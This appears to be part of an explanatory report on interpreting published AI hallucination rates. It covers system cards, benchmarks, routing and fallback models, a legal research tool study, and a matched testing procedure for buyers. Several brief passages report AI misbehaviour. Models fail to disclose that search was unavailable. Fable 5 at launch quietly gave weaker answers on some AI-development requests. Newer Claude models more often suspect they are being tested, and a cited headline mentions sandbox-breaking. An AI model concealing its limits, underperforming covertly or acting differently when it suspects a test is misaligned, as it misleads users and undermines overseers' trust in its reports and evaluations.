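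| Pair of results | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same chart | Yes | Same conversations and measures |
| Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 in the same chart | Yes | Same questions and scoring |
| GPT-6 Astra's error rate and GPT-5's 4.8% | No | Flagged conversations against typical ones, and any error against major errors |
| GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 from their own cards | No | Different questions and units |
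| Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Yes, for answers from memory | One evaluator used the same test for both |
| Anthropic's score for Mythos 5.1 and Artificial Analysis' score for Fable 5.1 | No | Different questions, version and safeguards |

The last two scores are not directly comparable, even though both are called AA-Omniscience and come from the same underlying model. Anthropic's 0.57 for Mythos equals 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale, where Fable 5.1 scored 46. But Anthropic used only the public questions, which could have entered a model's training data, and published its score before Artificial Analysis launched the new version of the test. Fable also has stricter safeguards than Mythos. Any of these differences could account for part of the 11-point gap.

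Developers sometimes warn readers about comparing new results with those in their earlier system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new final response to each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, and a judge looked for problems such as fabricated facts. OpenAI had changed this simulation so much since the previous card that it no longer considered the two sets of figures fully comparable. When OpenAI compared simulated GPT-5.5 results with real GPT-5.5 conversations, the rates typically differed by a factor of about 1.5. Comparing two simulated models is safer, because errors in the simulation affect both.

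In the card's other result, GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations. But the simulation appears to have predicted more fabricated facts, though OpenAI did not list this among the significant changes and notes that the judge for this category is less precise. These results are too weak to show whether GPT-5.6 Sol invents more or fewer facts than GPT-5.5 in ordinary use.

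Two cards may also report results for different versions or configurations of a model under the same name. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. It also revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because the original runs used the wrong configuration. Anyone who copies a figure from a card should record the date.

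### Prompts that an older model got wrong

Testing on flagged conversations shows whether a new model fixes mistakes that bothered users, but it can also make the new model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 20% of all prompts incorrectly, and the evaluator tests both on prompts that the old model got wrong. The old model might fail on 70% of these and the new one on 45%, because the models tend to fail on different prompts. The new model would then seem to make 36% fewer errors, even though both have the same error rate across all prompts.

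The effect is even stronger for the share of responses that repeat the flagged error, because a different model can easily make a different mistake. OpenAI says only that the conversations came from users of its "prior models". If most came from models older than GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison between Sol and Astra may be nearly fair. An evaluator could check by also collecting conversations that the new model's users flag after release, then running both models on both sets. If the new model is truly better, it should make fewer errors on the combined set.

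Response length also affects the measured hallucination rate, because OpenAI counts a response as hallucinated if it contains any error. On one health benchmark in OpenAI's July card, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were about 15% shorter than GPT-5.5's. Suppose its answers to the flagged conversations were also 15% shorter, and that each claim from either model has an independent 4% chance of being wrong. Cutting a response from 20 claims to 17 would then lower the share of responses with an error from 56% to 50%, without making the claims more accurate. OpenAI adjusts its health scores for length but does not describe doing so for hallucination rates.

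### What "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" means

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for ChatGPT, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests. The figure compares two OpenAI models on prompts that OpenAI chose. It gives neither model's actual rate, and the same reduction is compatible with very different ones:

| Predecessor's rate by claim | GPT-5.5 Instant's rate | Against a rival at 3% |
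|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.5% | Worse |
| 10% | 4.75% | Worse |
| 4% | 1.9% | Better |

The percentage alone doesn't show which row is right. Even if OpenAI gave the predecessor's rate, a rival's 3% would be a useful comparison only if it were measured with the same prompts, evidence and judge.

"Fewer hallucinated claims" can also refer to either the number of false claims or their share of all claims. Suppose the predecessor averages 10 claims per response and 10% are false, which is one false claim per response. If the new model averages 5 claims and 9.5% are false, it makes 0.475 false claims per response, or 52.5% fewer. The error rate per claim has barely changed, and most of the drop comes from shorter answers. To rule this out, a reader needs the average number of claims per response for each model.

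The relative improvement may also be smaller when measured per response rather than per claim. If each response has 10 claims and errors are independent, reducing the error rate per claim from 10% to 4.75% lowers the share of responses with at least one error from 65% to 39%, a relative reduction of about 41%. This figure would be different if errors cluster.

Readers can at least ask these questions about a precise percentage. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, which is less precise and likewise compares a model only with its own predecessor. Both statements may be accurate, and they matter to existing customers deciding whether to upgrade, but they don't help someone choose between the two companies.

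### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Much of the belief that reasoning models hallucinate more comes from the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. All three are reasoning models, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the increase. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, which led to more correct claims as well as more hallucinated ones.

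Evidence from four kinds of test gives a mixed picture:

| Material | Results |
|---|---|
| Summaries of short news articles (Vectara's old board) | GPT-5: 1.4% at high effort, 4.9% at minimal effort. o4-mini: 6.8% at low effort, 4.6% at the default, 5.1% at high effort |
| Summaries of longer, harder articles (Vectara's new board) | GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1: over 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't reason by default: 3.3% |
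| Typical ChatGPT prompts with search, by response | GPT-5: 4.8% for the reasoning version, 11.6% for the fast one. Older models: 22.0% for o3, 20.6% for GPT-4o |
| Closed-book questions (SimpleQA) | o4-mini: 75% wrong, 1% abstentions. gpt-5-thinking-mini: 26% wrong, 52% abstentions |
| Conversations with required citations (Fan and colleagues' benchmark) | GPT-5.2 with reasoning: 53.8% without search, 38.2% with it |

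The GPT-5 and o4-mini summaries are the best evidence in the table about the effect of reasoning, because only the effort setting changed. They show a clear benefit for GPT-5 on short articles and a smaller, uneven one for o4-mini. Reasoning models did badly on the new board, but the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involves different developers, model sizes and training. A plausible explanation is that models draw more conclusions of their own when they reason at length. A judge that accepts only what the article contains would flag these conclusions even when they are sensible.

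On typical ChatGPT prompts, reasoning seems to help in the newer pair of models but not in the older pair, although the models in each pair also differ in training. Search probably gives reasoning more chances to help, since a model can identify a missing fact, look it up and check the result.

Without search, reasoning can only help a model recall what it knows or decide whether to answer; it can't supply a fact the model never learned. The two small models on SimpleQA both reason but abstain at very different rates, so how developers train models to handle uncertainty can matter more than whether the models reason.

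The citation benchmark shows that a reasoning model can still hallucinate very often when it has to support specific claims with real sources. Those two rates can't show whether reasoning helped without results for GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off.

The general statement that reasoning models hallucinate more doesn't hold up, and neither does its opposite. These narrower ones do:

- More reasoning effort lowered GPT-5's hallucination rate on summaries of short news articles.
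- On typical ChatGPT prompts with search, the reasoning version of GPT-5 made about half as many errors per claim as the fast version.
- Some reasoning models guess on nearly every closed-book question, while others abstain on half.
- Several reasoning models had high rates when they summarised long, difficult articles under strict source-only grading.

A direct test would run one model at several effort levels on all four kinds of material and grade the answers with one judge per kind. OpenAI found that Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was largest at very low reasoning settings, which suggests that the test should include more than one model. The gap between two models may shrink or disappear at the effort level a buyer plans to use.

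### Why a product is not a model

Products usually add instructions, called a system prompt, to what the user types. They may also search the web, choose between models and block some requests. A company that hosts an open-weight model also chooses the software that runs it, and Roig found that one model fabricated more than twice as often on one set of servers as on another.

Models don't always tell the user when they can't search. OpenAI tested this by giving models tasks that normally require a search, making the search tool unavailable, and counting the final messages that didn't disclose the limitation. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the instructions it uses in its own products to discourage this behaviour. The rate may therefore be lower in ChatGPT, and may be closer to the test result in products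 that other developers build on the same model without those instructions.

Routing also changes the rate. GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT with a router that sent some requests to the fast version and others to the reasoning version. If 20% of requests go to the reasoning version and each version keeps its published rate, 10.2% of responses would contain a major error. If 60% do, 7.5% would. Real rates would also depend on which requests go to each version, since the router tends to send harder ones to the reasoning version. A company can change the router, and therefore the product's error rate, without renaming the product.

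When Anthropic's safeguards block a request to Claude Fable 5, the Claude apps pass it to an Opus model and tell the user, but the API has no automatic fallback by default. A person using the app and a company using the API can therefore get different results when they request the same model. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic uses Opus 4.8 for blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

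If a share *f* of requests goes to the fallback model, the product's hallucination rate is

(1 − *f*) × main model's rate + *f* × fallback model's rate

Artificial Analysis recorded Fable 5 passing about 8% of tasks to another model. If the main model hallucinated on 10% of requests and the fallback on 20%, the overall rate would be 10.8%. A biology department whose requests went to the fallback 90% of the time would see a rate of 19%, so the overall rate would greatly understate how often it encountered hallucinations.

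The fallback share also depends on whether sessions or requests are counted and on which prompts are used. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had expected fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session counts if any one of its requests is blocked, so the share of individual requests would normally be even lower. Artificial Analysis' 8% probably reflects a test with more science and cybersecurity than ordinary conversations.

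These safeguards can change quickly. At launch, Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Two days later, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to an Opus model. In early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. In the example above, a fall of that size would lower *f* from 8% to 3.6% and the product's rate from 10.8% to 10.4%, even if neither model changed.

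Anthropic acknowledges that its models are "not released as is" and reran part of its audit with the safeguards and fallbacks in place. It found minor regressions on several measures when a less aligned model took over the conversation. However, its AA-Omniscience result comes from Mythos 5.1, which most customers can't use. Fable should behave much like Mythos on ordinary topics, but in biology and cybersecurity the Mythos figure may not describe the model that answers the request.

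### The dispute over legal research tools

Outside evaluations of legal research tools show how much the results depend on which product the evaluators test. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put about 200 legal questions, some with a false premise, to commercial tools that answer from databases of cases and guidance. The researchers graded the answers by hand.

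An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. A misgrounded answer may be correct, but it cites a source that doesn't support it. This definition suits lawyers, who have to give a court a source for each point of law. A response counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or made a correct statement without a supporting citation.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
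|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | Over 60% | 17% | About 46% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of all questions, but Practical Law gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those were hallucinated. A buyer who looked only at the main hallucination rate would miss this difference.

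The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters' Practical Law tool but not Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, the company's product for general legal research. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers should have tested the Westlaw tool because Practical Law draws on a limited collection of practical guidance. The researchers replied that the company had refused their requests for access. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the later version of the study found that the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the Practical Law tool.

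Thomson Reuters had a fair point that the questions should match the product, and many of Practical Law's incomplete answers may reflect questions outside its collection. But the company couldn't reasonably expect outsiders to test a product they weren't able to use, and its result got worse when the product was changed. It also said its own tests found Westlaw's tool about 90% accurate on the kinds of questions customers ask. Both figures may be right for their own questions, since the Stanford set included difficult and misleading ones, but outsiders can't check this without the company's questions and grading rules.

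These rates describe 2024 products that both companies have since changed, so the rates shouldn't guide a purchase in late 2026. The study's definition and its separate count of incomplete answers are still useful for a new test.

### A procedure for buyers and regulators

Before using a published hallucination rate, a buyer should ask the vendor for:

- the exact product, model version, test date and reasoning effort
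- whether search was on, and which system prompt and safeguards were active
- where the questions came from and whether anyone selected them for difficulty
- the definition of an error, with the judge's full instructions
- counts of correct, incorrect, abstained, blocked and unclear responses
- the average number of claims per response
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity on answers from each model
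- the share of responses that came from a fallback model

A vendor may have good reasons to keep its test questions private, but it can still describe how it chose them and share a few examples. If it won't say how it defines an error or what the denominator is, the buyer should ignore the reported rate.

Buyers can't reliably rank two products on published figures if the figures use different questions, units, error definitions or benchmark versions, or if one vendor tested a model without the safeguards its customers get. If search settings differ, buyers can't use the figures to compare the underlying models, but they can still compare the products if each ran as customers use it. A vendor's relative improvement over its own older model is not a valid basis for ranking it against other vendors.

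When the published figures fail these checks, a small matched test can replace them. A law firm choosing between two research tools could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 300 questions at random from the firm's past research, including some that had no good answer. Remove client details.
2. Write down the error definition, the treatment of incomplete answers and the smallest gap that would change the decision.
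3. Put every question to both tools through ordinary customer accounts in the same week, with the settings that staff will use. Save the full responses, citations and any notice that another model answered.
4. Remove the product names, shuffle the responses and have lawyers label them. A second lawyer should label some of them independently.
5. Compare the tools question by question, and count incomplete answers separately.

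If testers use real questions and ordinary accounts, the vendor can't prepare a special version for the test, and the model is less likely to treat the questions as a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suppose both tools hallucinate on 24 of the 300 questions, tool A alone hallucinates on another 15, and tool B alone on another 33. Tool A's hallucination rate is then 13% and tool B's is 19%. The paired 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 points, so the firm can be fairly confident that tool A hallucinates less on its kind of work. With this many questions, a gap of 3 points could have been due to chance, and the firm could choose on price or on the number of incomplete answers.

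Labelling all 600 responses takes 100 hours at ten minutes each. The firm could instead have a language model judge every response, have lawyers label both tools' answers to 100 randomly chosen questions, and use those labels to correct the judge's estimate of the gap between the tools. This takes the lawyers about 33 hours but widens the interval, so it works best when the judge agrees closely with the lawyers.

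The firm should repeat part of the test after any major update. With 100 questions and a rate of 13%, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, so a short rerun will catch only a large change. Keeping the original responses lets the firm check that its lawyers haven't become stricter.

A regulator can use the same method and also require access to the product customers use, which the Stanford researchers couldn't get at first. It can keep its questions secret, require vendors to report changes to routing, safeguards or fallback models, and rerun the test when a change is likely to affect the result. If a vendor advertises a hallucination rate, the regulator can ask for the stored responses behind it and have its own experts label a random sample.
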